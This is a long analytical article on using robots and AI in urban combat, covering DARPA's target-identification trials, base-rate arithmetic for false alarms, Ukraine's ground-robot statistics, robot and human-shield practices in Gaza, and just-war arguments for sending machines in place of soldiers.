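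In an earlier experiment, Marines drew an area on a map and sent drones to scout it. Their commanders then asked for the drones to highlight people fleeing the scene. Root called the software change trivial, and the Marines were using it the next day. But families flee as well as fighters, and soldiers are likely to see a person highlighted on their screens as a threat. Finding out whom the software picks out could take months of testing.

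AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* reports that in Squad X, the force with artificial intelligence decided more slowly than its opponent, contrary to what Root's team had expected. The force was better informed and planned in more depth, while its opponent decided quickly because it was reacting. If this holds in a real city, the machines' main benefit may be time to check who someone is. Root did not expect the system, which Lockheed Martin built, to go into combat any time soon. He saw it as a way to experiment and collect data.

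### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The figures in this example are invented because URSA's are not public. Suppose drones observe 1,000 people, 10 of whom are fighters, so the base rate (the share of fighters before the machine has judged anyone) is 1 per cent. The test flags 90 per cent of the fighters but also 5 per cent of the civilians.

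The test flags 9 of the 10 fighters and 5 per cent of the 990 civilians, which is 49.5 civilians on average. Only 15 per cent of the roughly 58 people flagged are fighters, so a soldier who treated every flag as positive identification would be wrong more than five times out of six.

URSA's answer was to probe again. Suppose the drones give the flagged people a second test that is just as accurate, and its errors are independent of the first test's. About 8 fighters fail both tests, but only 5 per cent of the wrongly flagged civilians do, or 2 to 3 people. Of those who fail twice, 77 per cent are fighters.

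That improvement depends on the errors being independent. A deaf man who misses one spoken warning, for example, will miss the next. If half of the wrongly flagged civilians fail again for similar reasons, about 25 civilians remain alongside the 8 fighters, and only about 25 per cent of the people still flagged are fighters.

| Invented example | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
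| Everyone observed | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Failed one test | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Failed two independent tests | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Failed two tests, half the civilians for the same reason | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |

Odds give the same result. Before any test, the odds that a person is a fighter are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A fighter is 18 times as likely as a civilian to fail the first test (90 per cent against 5), so a failure multiplies the odds by 18. If the second test is independent, failing it multiplies the odds by 18 again. But if half of the wrongly flagged civilians also fail the second test, a fighter is only 1.8 times as likely as they are to fail it (90 per cent against 50), so the second failure multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

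Root's idea of trying a laser when someone has not heard a message makes sense for this reason. It would rule out deafness, but panic, confusion or an urgent need to cross the street could still make a person fail every test. A supervisor who reads that someone has failed three tests needs to ask whether one cause could explain all three.

Repeated tests also miss more fighters. A single test misses one fighter in ten on average, but the drones miss nearly two in ten if they report a person only after he fails two tests. An army could instead demand a single test with fewer false alarms. That test would have to catch the same 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,000 for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

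The first test is more reliable for clearing people than for identifying fighters. Of the roughly 940 people it does not flag, only one is a fighter. Soldiers could use this to leave most residents alone and look more carefully at the rest. This fits Root's preferred description of URSA as a way to help civilians get out of the way, more than a way to find targets. Assuming that everyone unflagged was harmless would still be dangerous, particularly once fighters knew how to pass the test.

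The proportion of fighters among the people present matters as much as the machine's accuracy. If most residents had left and half of the remaining 100 people were fighters, the same test would flag 45 fighters and between 2 and 3 civilians, and 95 per cent of its flags would be right. Commanders rarely know this proportion. Even after the battle of Mosul, published estimates of the number of defenders differed fourfold. With similar uncertainty here, there could be 10 fighters among 1,000 people or 40, and the share of correct flags would be 15 per cent with 10 fighters and 43 per cent with 40.

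### When the city is not like the test site

Any error rate is measured on particular people in particular places. Volunteers at a test site know that the drone will not hurt them, but residents of a city where small drones drop grenades have good reason to run from one, and the software might count running as evasion. If the false alarm rate rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the test in the invented example would flag 198 civilians along with the 9 fighters, and only 4 per cent of the flags would be right. The operator might see no sign on the screen that the rate had risen.

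Root agreed that developers also had to consider cultural differences. One response NEED's vehicles might look for was compliance with a simple request, such as to turn around. This test works only if the person understands the language and recognises who is giving the order.

Object recognition has the same weakness, though it is less severe. Kitware warns that software can outperform people at some tasks but fail in surprising ways at others, because its training data were biased or because someone deliberately altered what the camera records. Root concluded from Squad X that armies should train their systems on military data instead of whatever a company can find. His team collected nearly a terabyte in its final experiment. Such data should help systems recognise uniforms, weapons and terrain, but will help less with frightened families, because Marine exercises do not usually include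 them.

Simulation can supply some of the missing scenes, and ASIMOV relies on it heavily. But DARPA acknowledges that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors record. Nearly half of CERBERUS's reports in the Subterranean Challenge scored no points, even though the objects it was looking for, such as backpacks and mannequins, cannot move or deceive as people can.

### The wounded and the surrendering

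A fighter can stop being a lawful target within seconds. If he drops his rifle and raises his hands, or a wound leaves him unable to fight, soldiers may no longer attack him unless he resumes fighting or tries to escape. His uniform and face stay the same, so software that has correctly labelled him a fighter would have to detect his new status from a small change in posture, perhaps through smoke or from a poor angle.

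Probes could be especially misleading when someone is wounded or trying to surrender. A badly wounded man may be unable to turn around, walk to the nearest building or react to a laser dot. He would fail each test because of his injuries, but the record would make it look as if he had refused every instruction. A still image might also show a weapon lying beside him. Someone trying to surrender could look threatening because he may come out of a doorway and walk towards the soldiers. Squad X's ground system concentrated on doorways, and URSA's example treated movement towards a military installation as suspicious.

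*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a more helpful use. In its scenario, a vehicle with cameras overlooks a city divided by a river, with a demilitarised zone on the far bank. An uncrewed aircraft detects wounded soldiers, and an artificial intelligence assistant passes the report to the operator. A person can then look at the images and send help. A false alarm wastes some time and perhaps a journey, but a wounded man labelled as a threat may die.

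Radio delays make the problem worse. A robot that finds an armed man in a cellar may have to return to radio range before it can report him, and by then he may have put down the weapon. A squad should therefore treat an old label as a reason to look again.

### Enemies who know the test

Fighters have strong reasons to look like civilians. The law of war forbids them from posing as civilians to kill or wound an enemy, but a robot may still face fighters who do. AFCEA reports that in one Squad X experiment, camouflage also helped some Marines evade the recognition software on drones.

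The invented test was useful because fighters failed it 18 times as often as civilians, but fighters can disguise themselves by acting like civilians. Once they learn that a drone will ask people to go indoors, they can go indoors. If fighters failed the test no more often than civilians, they would make up 1 per cent of the people flagged, the same share as in the crowd. The developers could make the software flag people more readily, but it would then flag more civilians as well.

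An enemy could also make civilians look hostile to URSA. Fighters who had worked out its rules and were willing to use human shields, as Islamic State was in Mosul, might order a resident to keep walking towards the Americans whatever the drone said. The resident would then have the record that the system associates with hostile intent, and the fighters could watch how the soldiers responded.

*Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) describes an earlier DARPA programme, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making, which built software between 2004 and 2008 to estimate an enemy's hidden positions, intentions and possible deceptions in urban wargames. The software followed an insurgent-like force fighting infantry backed by armour and aircraft. This was an easier starting point than URSA's, because URSA first had to work out who belonged to the enemy.

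### Do soldiers judge any better?

Frightened soldiers misjudge people too, so comparing a machine with a perfect observer would be unfair. The driver in Root's example gets 15 seconds, and a resident standing behind a door when soldiers burst in gets far less time. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait while someone puts down a bag or finds his glasses.

People also make such mistakes when they are safe and have plenty of time. In August 2021, US forces watched a white car in Kabul by drone for about eight hours. They misread the ordinary errands of its driver, an aid worker, as preparations for an attack and took him for an Islamic State bomber. Their strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, as the Pentagon admitted the following month. A machine trained on labels from people who make this mistake could learn to make it too.

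A fair comparison would put soldiers and machines in front of the same people, with the same information and the same time to decide, and count both the fighters they missed and the civilians they flagged as fighters. One disaster does not give an error rate, and neither does DARPA's remark that human judgement was the most reliable method available. DARPA knew how to compare people with machines. In its wargames of the 2000s, the commander had human staff in half the games and none in the other half, so researchers could compare the staff's assessment of the battle with the software's. NEED was to compare its vehicles with unaided people and with people who had only passive machine detection.

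Root said URSA would not be right, but would be "better than the nothing we have now". Soldiers already have their own judgement, though, and the same arithmetic applies to it. If they wrongly suspect 20 per cent of civilians, a machine that wrongly suspects 5 per cent would spare many people a frightening encounter, even though most of its flags would be false. But it could make things worse if soldiers treated a flag as permission to shoot when they would otherwise have waited.

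Robots may provide much of their benefit without judging anyone. A remotely operated robot with a camera and a loudspeaker could go through the door, let a soldier talk to the person inside and give both of them more than a few seconds to respond. If software labels the person, the soldier who checks the label should ideally look at the images before reading it. Otherwise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, may lead the soldier to repeat the machine's mistake. The two judgements would then not be independent, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the person was a fighter.

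## What have machines done in trials and in recent wars?

Most of the ground robots now at war carry supplies or wounded men, which can save soldiers' lives without requiring the robot to judge anyone. Ukraine reports that its ground robots completed more than 203,000 such missions between January and November 2026. Few ground robots have searched a building. American trials come closer to what infantry want in a city, but they took place in simulations and on training grounds. In Gaza, Israeli troops have sent drones, dogs and robots into buildings ahead of them, and some of the soldiers involved say that troops have also sent Palestinian detainees.

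### Simulations and exercises

In September 2019 the US Army ran nearly a dozen simulated battles at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which a platoon of 40 soldiers on foot had to dislodge about 120 defenders. The Army would normally give this job to a battalion of over 600. The platoon did badly with ordinary equipment, but with dozens of drones and ground robots added, it won repeatedly without losing a soldier, according to Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019).

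The players were a captain, Philip Belanger, and four subordinates. They knew only what their simulated soldiers and machines could detect, and the software calculated whether each soldier survived each attack. Drones let them find and attack defenders from 5,000 metres away instead of about 500. On the first attempt, the drones found the enemy but then had to wait for the slower ground robots that carried the firepower, which gave the defenders time to prepare. After two or three attempts, the players could bring in the drones and ground robots together.

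This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The machines did not exist, although companies and Army laboratories had said they could build them. In the simulation, the robots found their own way to any area the players chose. The defenders could not shoot the drones down, an assumption Breaking Defense called unlikely to hold for Russian troops. The platoon was also supposed to have artificial intelligence that combined all the sensor data into one clear picture. No such software existed, so a neutral team of people read the data and sent Belanger's players text messages. The simulation therefore left out much of the difficulty of recognising an enemy. Breaking Defense mentions no civilians in the scenario, and a platoon attacking from five kilometres away would depend on its machines to notice them.

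A company of Marines had tried real machines the year before, at an urban training centre in Indiana. *Human-robot teams take on urban terrains in Indiana-based training* (Strode, 2018) describes how a swarm of small drones found two men on a rooftop who were playing the enemy. The operator reported the sighting, the platoon commander approved a strike, and the Marines used a Switchblade, a small drone that explodes on its target. One Marine said that the men saw the swarm coming, tried to hide and were out of action 45 seconds later. The speed impressed the Marines, but it would be worrying in an inhabited city, because a family on a roof would also try to hide from a swarm of drones.

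In 2023 an experimental company at the same Georgia base, by then called Fort Moore, practised an urban assault in which robots rushed across open ground in place of soldiers. General James Rainey, the head of Army Futures Command, called the unit the Army's first to integrate people and machines in the light infantry (Military Times, 2023). A longer project, 10X, then put robots into an infantry platoon, with help from the laboratory that had run the 2019 simulation. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the project aims to improve manoeuvre, awareness and effectiveness.

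None of these accounts gives the number of soldiers "killed" both with and without the robots. The only remaining evidence on lives spared is the 2019 simulation, and its figure of zero was generated by a computer.

American purchases of robots that carry the wounded are at an early stage. TechRadar reports that the maker of one such robot, the UNEX, reached the final of a competition and gained access, through an American partner, to a ten-year contracting channel. This makes it easier for the Army to order the robot, but it is not an order. These robots are attractive because no medical crew has to cross the most exposed ground. Ukraine already uses robots to carry the wounded every day.

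### Ukraine's 203,000 missions

Small attack drones have made it deadly to move near Ukraine's front line. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, writes that the drones have effectively stopped ordinary vehicles from delivering supplies, rotating troops or collecting casualties there. Lorries stop well short of the front, smaller vehicles take the load further, and soldiers used to carry it the last stretch on foot. Robots now do much of this work.

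The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives monthly figures for supply and evacuation missions, which rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports the ministry's latest figures, a record 31,769 missions in November and 203,019 since the start of the year. The September figure below is that total minus the figures for the other months. The ministry has slightly revised the figures for some months. The last column gives the number of Russian ground robots that Ukraine reports hitting with drones, where monthly figures are available.

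| 2026 | Missions by Ukrainian ground robots | Russian ground robots hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,664 | 370 |
| July | 19,940 | 456 |
| August | 25,143 | 511 |
| September | about 28,500 | – |
| October | 31,398 | – |
| November | 31,769 | – |

These figures come from a government at war that hopes to sell its systems abroad or trade them for weapons, as The New York Times' *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same* notes. They are unlikely to be entirely made up, because units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a defence innovation body, check the entries. But units also earn points to spend on equipment for these missions, so they have a good reason to log everything they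 can.

Some of the growth may also reflect wider reporting. In Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the then defence minister said the number of units reporting missions had risen from 117 to 230 in five months. If those months were January to May, each unit reported on average about 64 missions in January and 61 in May, so the early growth came almost entirely from more units reporting. Many of the added units had probably just received their first robots, but others may already have been using robots without reporting their missions.

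The ministry's series leaves out combat, so it cannot show what share of all missions involved fighting. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one unit, the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each would need 15,000 journeys on foot to move 300 tons. According to the Modern War Institute, ground robots handle 90 per cent of supply in the contested cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad.

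This is the best evidence that machines spare soldiers on a large scale, though not every trip by a robot replaces one by a soldier. Bidochko notes that heavy flying drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions, so the alternative to a ground robot is sometimes another machine. An army that can deliver more cheaply will also deliver more, so some of the batteries and building materials that robots now carry might never have reached the front without them.

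Ukrainian companies delivered 15,000 robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracted for more than 22,000 by late August 2026, according to its *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

### People steer them, and flying drones do the scouting

Soldiers operate most of these machines remotely, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains. Some operators use a fibre-optic cable because nobody can jam it, but it limits the robot's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Robots have some autonomous functions, such as highlighting enemy positions on the operator's screen, but few drive themselves. The operator is much safer than a soldier making the same journey, although RAND doubts that remote operation greatly reduces the number of people an army needs.

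*Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes such operators at work. They belonged to NC13, a unit of the Third Army Corps that specialises in armed ground robots. From a command centre in the Kharkiv region, they used game-style controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees, which they watched in black and white on their screens.

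The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically but have no automatic firing option. One of its staff told the BBC, in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, that the software might fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because they may be wearing the same uniform. The company could enable automatic firing but wants more experience first. If the software cannot reliably tell two armies apart, it is not ready to tell fighters from residents in a city.

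The Ukrainian Land Forces' *Unmanned and Robotic Systems* describes a fairly clear division of labour in which aerial drones do the reconnaissance, correct artillery fire, detect enemy raiding parties and locate the wounded, while ground robots carry out engineering, supply and evacuation. Ground robots also do some reconnaissance, but a flying drone is faster and can look over an obstacle that would stop a wheeled vehicle. The war in Ukraine therefore provides little evidence about using ground robots to enter buildings and find out who is inside.

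### Bringing back the wounded

Attempts to rescue one soldier can kill or injure several others. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes a case in which a drone hit an armoured vehicle on its way to a casualty and killed the driver. Six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same man. The average wait for evacuation was a week, and some soldiers died waiting.

Some units have used robots for rescues that would be too dangerous for soldiers. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His comrades sent six robots to fetch him, but the Russians or the terrain destroyed them all. The seventh completed a 64-kilometre mission and brought him back alive. An army would be unlikely to send seven rescue parties, and sending even two might have lost more people than it saved. *The architecture of the future battlefield* (2025), published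 by the Ukrainian military outlet ArmyInform, states that robots are for tasks that a person could still do, but only with too great a loss.

In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, Ukrainian commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon ground robot to collect a wounded soldier. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours. A Russian drone hit the robot on the way and the operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. He was also lucky, because the robot has no medic on board, as a crewed ambulance does, and a casualty may travel for hours with nobody to stop his bleeding.

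Armies publicise the rescues that succeed, so these two cases don't show how often robots fail. The 3rd Assault Brigade makes a broader claim, that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. If that is accurate, robot evacuation is routine in at least one large unit, whatever the survival rate.

Soldiers still take some of the risk. An officer quoted by Small Wars Journal (2025) said evacuations need diversions, artillery support and drones to give the casualty the best chance. Robots also get stuck. UNITED24 Media published a photograph of soldiers helping one that had driven onto sand near Druzhkivka in November 2026.

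### How many machines are lost?

Estimates of how often robots fail vary widely. A company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to a drone and one to an operator's mistake. Another Ukrainian officer, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five.

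Both may be right about different routes. If each attempt has an 80% chance of failing, independently of the others, six failures in a row would happen about a quarter of the time (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26), so the story of the seventh robot would be fairly ordinary. If a unit lost only one robot in 30, six losses in a row would be practically impossible.

The higher failure rate cannot be typical, however. If only one attempt in five succeeded, the ministry's 203,000 successful missions would imply about 812,000 failures, and Ukraine has nowhere near enough robots to lose one each time. Some failed robots may turn back and try again, but more likely, most supply routes are much safer than the ones the officer had in mind. Ukraine does not appear to publish its robot losses, so nobody outside the army can work out a real average.

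Ukraine publishes counts of the Russian ground robots it has hit. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) covers the period up to mid-September, and the number had passed 4,000 by late November. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022, fewer in the whole war than the ministry counted in eleven months. The ministry includes robots that its drones disabled without destroying, and perhaps some that Russia repaired and lost again, which may explain part of the difference.

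Ukraine also says that losing these robots forces Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If true, this would be good evidence that the robots had been sparing Russian soldiers, but the claim comes from the side that is destroying the robots.

### Assaults without infantry

Ukraine has also used ground robots to attack, as in the assault near Lyptsi in December 2024. An officer of the Third Army Corps told The New York Times that robots later assaulted a trench in the Kharkiv region that soldiers had already died trying to storm. Some robots also hold ground. One with a machine gun reportedly kept a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute.

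Russian soldiers have surrendered to these machines. Three did so near Lyman in January 2026, and NC13's deputy commander said that at least two soldiers had surrendered to his unit's robots. An operator in a command centre can safely wait while a man puts down his rifle. Operators can also use the same machines to kill without looking closely at their targets. In January the 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of a robot loaded with 12 anti-tank mines attacking Russian troops sheltering in a building.

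In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described the largest reported assault by ground robots, an attack near Lyman by 28 Ukrainian machines, and said Russian forces had repelled it. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays their account that two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight were wheeled bombs meant to explode at the Russian positions.

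*Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, gives the same figures and adds that soldiers controlled the robots remotely, that no Ukrainian infantry took part and that, according to Russian sources, drones stopped the advance. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) also concludes that the Russian drones won. The number of robots still comes from Russian channels, which have reasons to make the attack sound large.

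24 Канал considers the technological precedent the main achievement, and says no Ukrainians were killed or wounded in the attack because no infantry took part. If 28 soldiers had made the same attack, many would probably have died. But the robots did not take the position, and an army that still needs it has to attack again, perhaps with soldiers. A robot assault spares soldiers only if it succeeds, or if the army would otherwise have sent soldiers to make the same failed attack.

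Infantry remained necessary even in Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's successful offensive near Lyman that autumn. The commander of NC13 said that robots did up to 80 per cent of supply work and 90 per cent of casualty evacuation, and in effect replaced about 6,000 infantrymen in the most dangerous places. The 6,000 figure is the commander's estimate of labour replaced, not deaths avoided. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) gives more credit to the infantry. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground.

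*'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. The Third Army Corps wanted machines to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. But Reuters found that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or trench as an infantry team can. The Lowy Institute also lists urban buildings among the places where Ukraine still needs soldiers.

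24 Канал describes a tactic that depends less on remote operation. Heavy drones set ground robots down more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then move towards their assigned targets autonomously. The report gives no figures for how often this happens or succeeds.

### Why an emptied town is a poor guide

Robots handle 90 per cent of the supply in the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad, but most residents left before the heaviest fighting, so this does not prove that robots can work in cities where many civilians remain. RAND notes that the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front, and few families who can leave stay there.

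In a town emptied of civilians, nearly everyone left is a fighter, so an operator who takes a moving figure for an enemy will usually be right. That would not be so in a district where thousands of people were still fetching water. In the attack with 12 anti-tank mines, for example, the main question was whether Russians were in the building, while in Mosul there might also have been families in the basement.

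The tasks also differ, because a supply robot travels to a position where soldiers on its own side are expecting it. It does not have to open doors, climb to the fourth floor or identify who is behind a curtain. Ukraine has shown that remotely operated machines can replace soldiers on exposed supply routes, but it has tested them much less at going first into unknown buildings, which is what American infantry want them to do.

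### Gaza

When Israeli ground forces invaded Gaza in October 2023, they entered crowded cities with a large network of tunnels underneath. They have since flown small drones into buildings, sent in dogs with cameras, and used robots to inspect tunnels for fighters and bombs. The Israeli military has released footage of some of these searches, but it does not appear to have published how often the machines missed someone or how many soldiers they kept from harm.

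The Israeli military has also turned old M113 armoured carriers into remotely controlled bombs. Soldiers fill a vehicle with explosives, steer it between buildings and set it off. No soldier has to enter a street that may be mined, but the blast can bring down nearby houses. The military used these vehicles heavily in Gaza City in September 2025, when many residents were still there. Palestinians call them "robots", and in the broad sense they are ground robots. Unlike a scouting robot, an exploding vehicle does not give anyone more time to find out who is inside a building, and it may shift much of the danger onto residents.

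Some Israeli units sent Palestinians into buildings ahead of soldiers. In May 2025 the Associated Press published interviews with seven Palestinians who said soldiers had used them as human shields in Gaza and the West Bank, and with two Israeli soldiers who said they had taken part. One of the Palestinians, Ayman Abu Hamadan, said that troops dressed him in army fatigues, fixed a camera to his forehead and made him enter houses to check for bombs and gunmen. An Israeli officer said that orders often came from above and that at times nearly every platoon used a Palestinian in this way. He also said that soldiers from another unit had shot one of these men by mistake. The newspaper Haaretz had published similar accounts in August 2024.

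The Israeli military told the Associated Press that it strictly prohibits using civilians as shields or forcing them to take part in operations, and regularly reminds troops of this. It said it was investigating several cases but gave no details. In 2005, Israel's Supreme Court ruled against the military's use of Palestinian civilians in arrest operations. Israel has long accused Hamas of using civilians as shields.

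Nine witnesses cannot establish how common the practice was, but the two soldiers had no obvious reason to incriminate themselves. Abu Hamadan, with a camera on his forehead, was doing the job that armies want to give to robots. The Israeli military is among the best equipped in the world and already had drones, dogs and robots. More machines might have reduced the temptation to use detainees, but a unit that ignores the law because using a prisoner is quicker may continue to do so even with more robots, unless its commanders stop it.

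### What nobody has counted

The Ukrainian ministry describes each robot mission as lives "potentially saved". Estimating the number of lives saved requires knowing how many of the journeys soldiers would otherwise have made, how many soldiers would have gone each time, and how likely each was to die. Suppose one soldier would have made each of the 203,000 journeys. If the risk of death was one in 1,000 per journey, the robots saved about 200 lives. If it was one in 100, they saved about 2,000. These risks are invented, and no published figures show which is closer to the real one. The estimate should also subtract any soldiers who die launching, repairing or recovering the robots.

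There is even less information about civilians. Ukraine's mission counts do not show whether ground robots have injured residents or helped them to safety. Published death tolls for Gaza do not separate people killed by explosive vehicles from those killed by bombs and shells. There is also no count of residents who survived because soldiers used a drone to check a room before firing.

Halme, Andersson and colleagues, in *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles*, call reporting on how unmanned systems perform in casualty evacuation scarce and "understandably incomplete", since armies at war have good reasons to hide their losses. Ukraine could probably come closest to measuring this performance, because its Delta system already holds a record of successful missions. The army would also need to record failed missions and compare casualties on similar routes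 where one unit used robots and another sent soldiers on foot.

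## Is there a duty to send a machine instead of a soldier?

An army often has a duty to send a machine if the machine only has to look. If it has a robot that can inspect a suspected bomb, it has no good reason to send a person first. The case is weaker for a robot that enters a family's flat, and much weaker if the robot carries a gun and chooses its own targets. The philosopher Bradley Strawser made the best-known argument for a duty to use machines in 2010, writing about drone aircraft. Critics object that killing without risk is wrong, that nobody can give a machine the right to kill, and that governments will fight more readily if their soldiers are safer.

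### The principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser had served eight years in the US Air Force. He said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that he began with ethical suspicions about drones and was surprised by his own conclusion. His paper, "Moral Predators", relies on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). Under this principle, a commander who orders soldiers to achieve something good must, other things being equal, choose a means that is just, does not make the world worse and does not endanger the soldiers' lives, unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could.

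The principle permits very dangerous orders if the mission needs them, and read literally, it permits too many. Olsthoorn mentions the Kaiten, a Japanese torpedo of the Second World War that carried a volunteer pilot with no chance of survival. The pilot made the torpedo slightly more accurate, so a literal reader could say that the principle allowed his death because nothing safer would have worked as well. Strawser presumably did not mean this. A sensible version of the principle has to weigh how much a dangerous method helps the mission against how likely it is to kill the soldier who uses it.

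His rule for drones, which the philosopher Erich Riesen quotes in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* on the Blog of the APA, is clearer on this point. It requires a military to replace crewed aircraft with drones in any just action if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". A small loss of capability therefore does not justify risking a pilot.

The argument applies only to an army fighting for a just cause. Strawser's examples are Poland resisting Germany in the Second World War and Kuwait resisting Iraq. An army fighting an unjust war could protect its soldiers more simply by bringing them home. This condition will restrain few commanders, because most believe their side is in the right. Strawser also distinguished drones from the policies under which they are used, and told UConn Today that the CIA's use of drones to kill suspects raised serious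 questions about national sovereignty and due process.

Strawser also refused to extend the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he said. *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a blog post that summarises the paper, reports that he wanted Western countries to ban the development of fully autonomous weapons while continuing to use drones.

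### From aircraft to ground robots

The risk-shifting argument applies the same reasoning to any dangerous task:

1. Commanders must not order soldiers to take a lethal risk that the mission does not require.
2. A machine can do this task without a significant loss of capability.
3. No equally strong reason counts against using the machine.
4. The commander must therefore send the machine.

Few people would reject the rule against needless risk, but it calls for a machine only if the machine can do the job and there is no strong reason not to use it. Both conditions depend on the task, and they are harder to meet on the ground than in the air. A drone aircraft does much the same job as a crewed one, with the pilot sitting somewhere else. A ground robot is a much poorer substitute for an infantryman, because it may be able to look into a bedroom but can't comfort a child or help an old man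 down the stairs.

However, a commander can often send the robot first and a soldier only if the robot fails. Suppose bomb technicians have a 1 per cent chance of dying each time they approach a device. Over 100 devices, one technician would die on average. If a robot could deal with 70 of the devices, technicians would approach only the other 30, and the average would fall to 0.3 deaths. This robot is worse at the job than a technician, yet the commander should send it first, provided that the delay does no harm and a failed attempt does not make the bomb more dangerous. Requiring the robot to be nearly as capable as a soldier is therefore too strict for this kind of work, as long as trying the robot first does little harm.

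Whether an army has a duty to buy robots is a harder question. Suppose the same money would buy either robots that save two soldiers a year or medical training that saves five. An army that wanted to protect its soldiers would pay for the training. Riesen argues that armies have strong reasons to develop machines that might greatly reduce soldiers' risks later. That is reasonable, but those machines still have to compete for funding with armour, medics and everything else that keeps soldiers alive.

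### A bomb, a tunnel and a flat

The argument for sending a robot is strongest when the task is to inspect a suspected bomb. Suppose a squad finds a backpack at the bottom of a stairwell with wires sticking out. The backpack will not move, so the robot can be slow and its operator can take as long as necessary to look. Residents upstairs would be in danger whether a robot or a soldier inspected the bag, so the squad should try to get them out first. A commander might still send a technician if someone were trapped beside the bomb and the robot would take too long.

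The duty to send a robot depends on the task, so it does not cover everything the same robot can do. In July 2016, police in Dallas put an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. Showing that robots should inspect bombs is not enough to justify that decision. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute argues that the legal responsibility was the same as if the operator had carried the charge there himself, but warns that police may overuse lethal force when it puts no officers at risk.

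Searching a tunnel is more complicated because soldiers have to rely on what the robot finds, and even the best teams in the Subterranean Challenge missed many objects. If a robot finds nothing and soldiers then enter less carefully, sending it could make them less safe. A commander should usually send a robot in first, but should not treat its search as proof that the tunnel is empty. There may also be a safer way to achieve the goal than sending anybody in. Iraqi engineers in Mosul sealed tunnels as they advanced, although this is acceptable only if nobody is trapped inside.

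Arming the tunnel robot would change the argument, because if it lost contact with its operator, it would have to either hold its fire or choose its own targets. Strawser's argument does not support a machine that chooses its own targets, and the robot is most likely to lose contact in the deep passages where soldiers would most like to send it.

An inhabited flat is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a squad believes a gunman is on the third floor, and a family may be there too. The squad has to find the gunman without killing the family, which means persuading frightened people to come out and noticing if one of them is wounded. Ukraine's ground robots cannot do this the way infantry can, but if an unarmed one could climb the stairs, it could go to the door first and let its operator talk to whoever was inside. This seems worth doing whenever time allows.

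An armed robot in the same doorway needs a much stronger justification. Strawser's principle rules out means that are unjust or make the world worse, so a commander cannot count the soldiers the robot saves and ignore the residents it may kill. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends some autonomous weapons but treats the crucial question as whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly. However, even a crude robot might be safer for the family if the squad would otherwise ask a tank to shell the third floor.

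| Task | Can a machine do it? | Main reason for caution | Is there a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected bomb | Usually | Delay, if someone needs rescuing | Yes, in most cases |
| Search a tunnel | In part | Soldiers may trust an incomplete search | Yes, to send it first |
| Look into an inhabited flat, unarmed and remotely operated | In part | Stairs, doors and frightened residents | Probably, if time allows |
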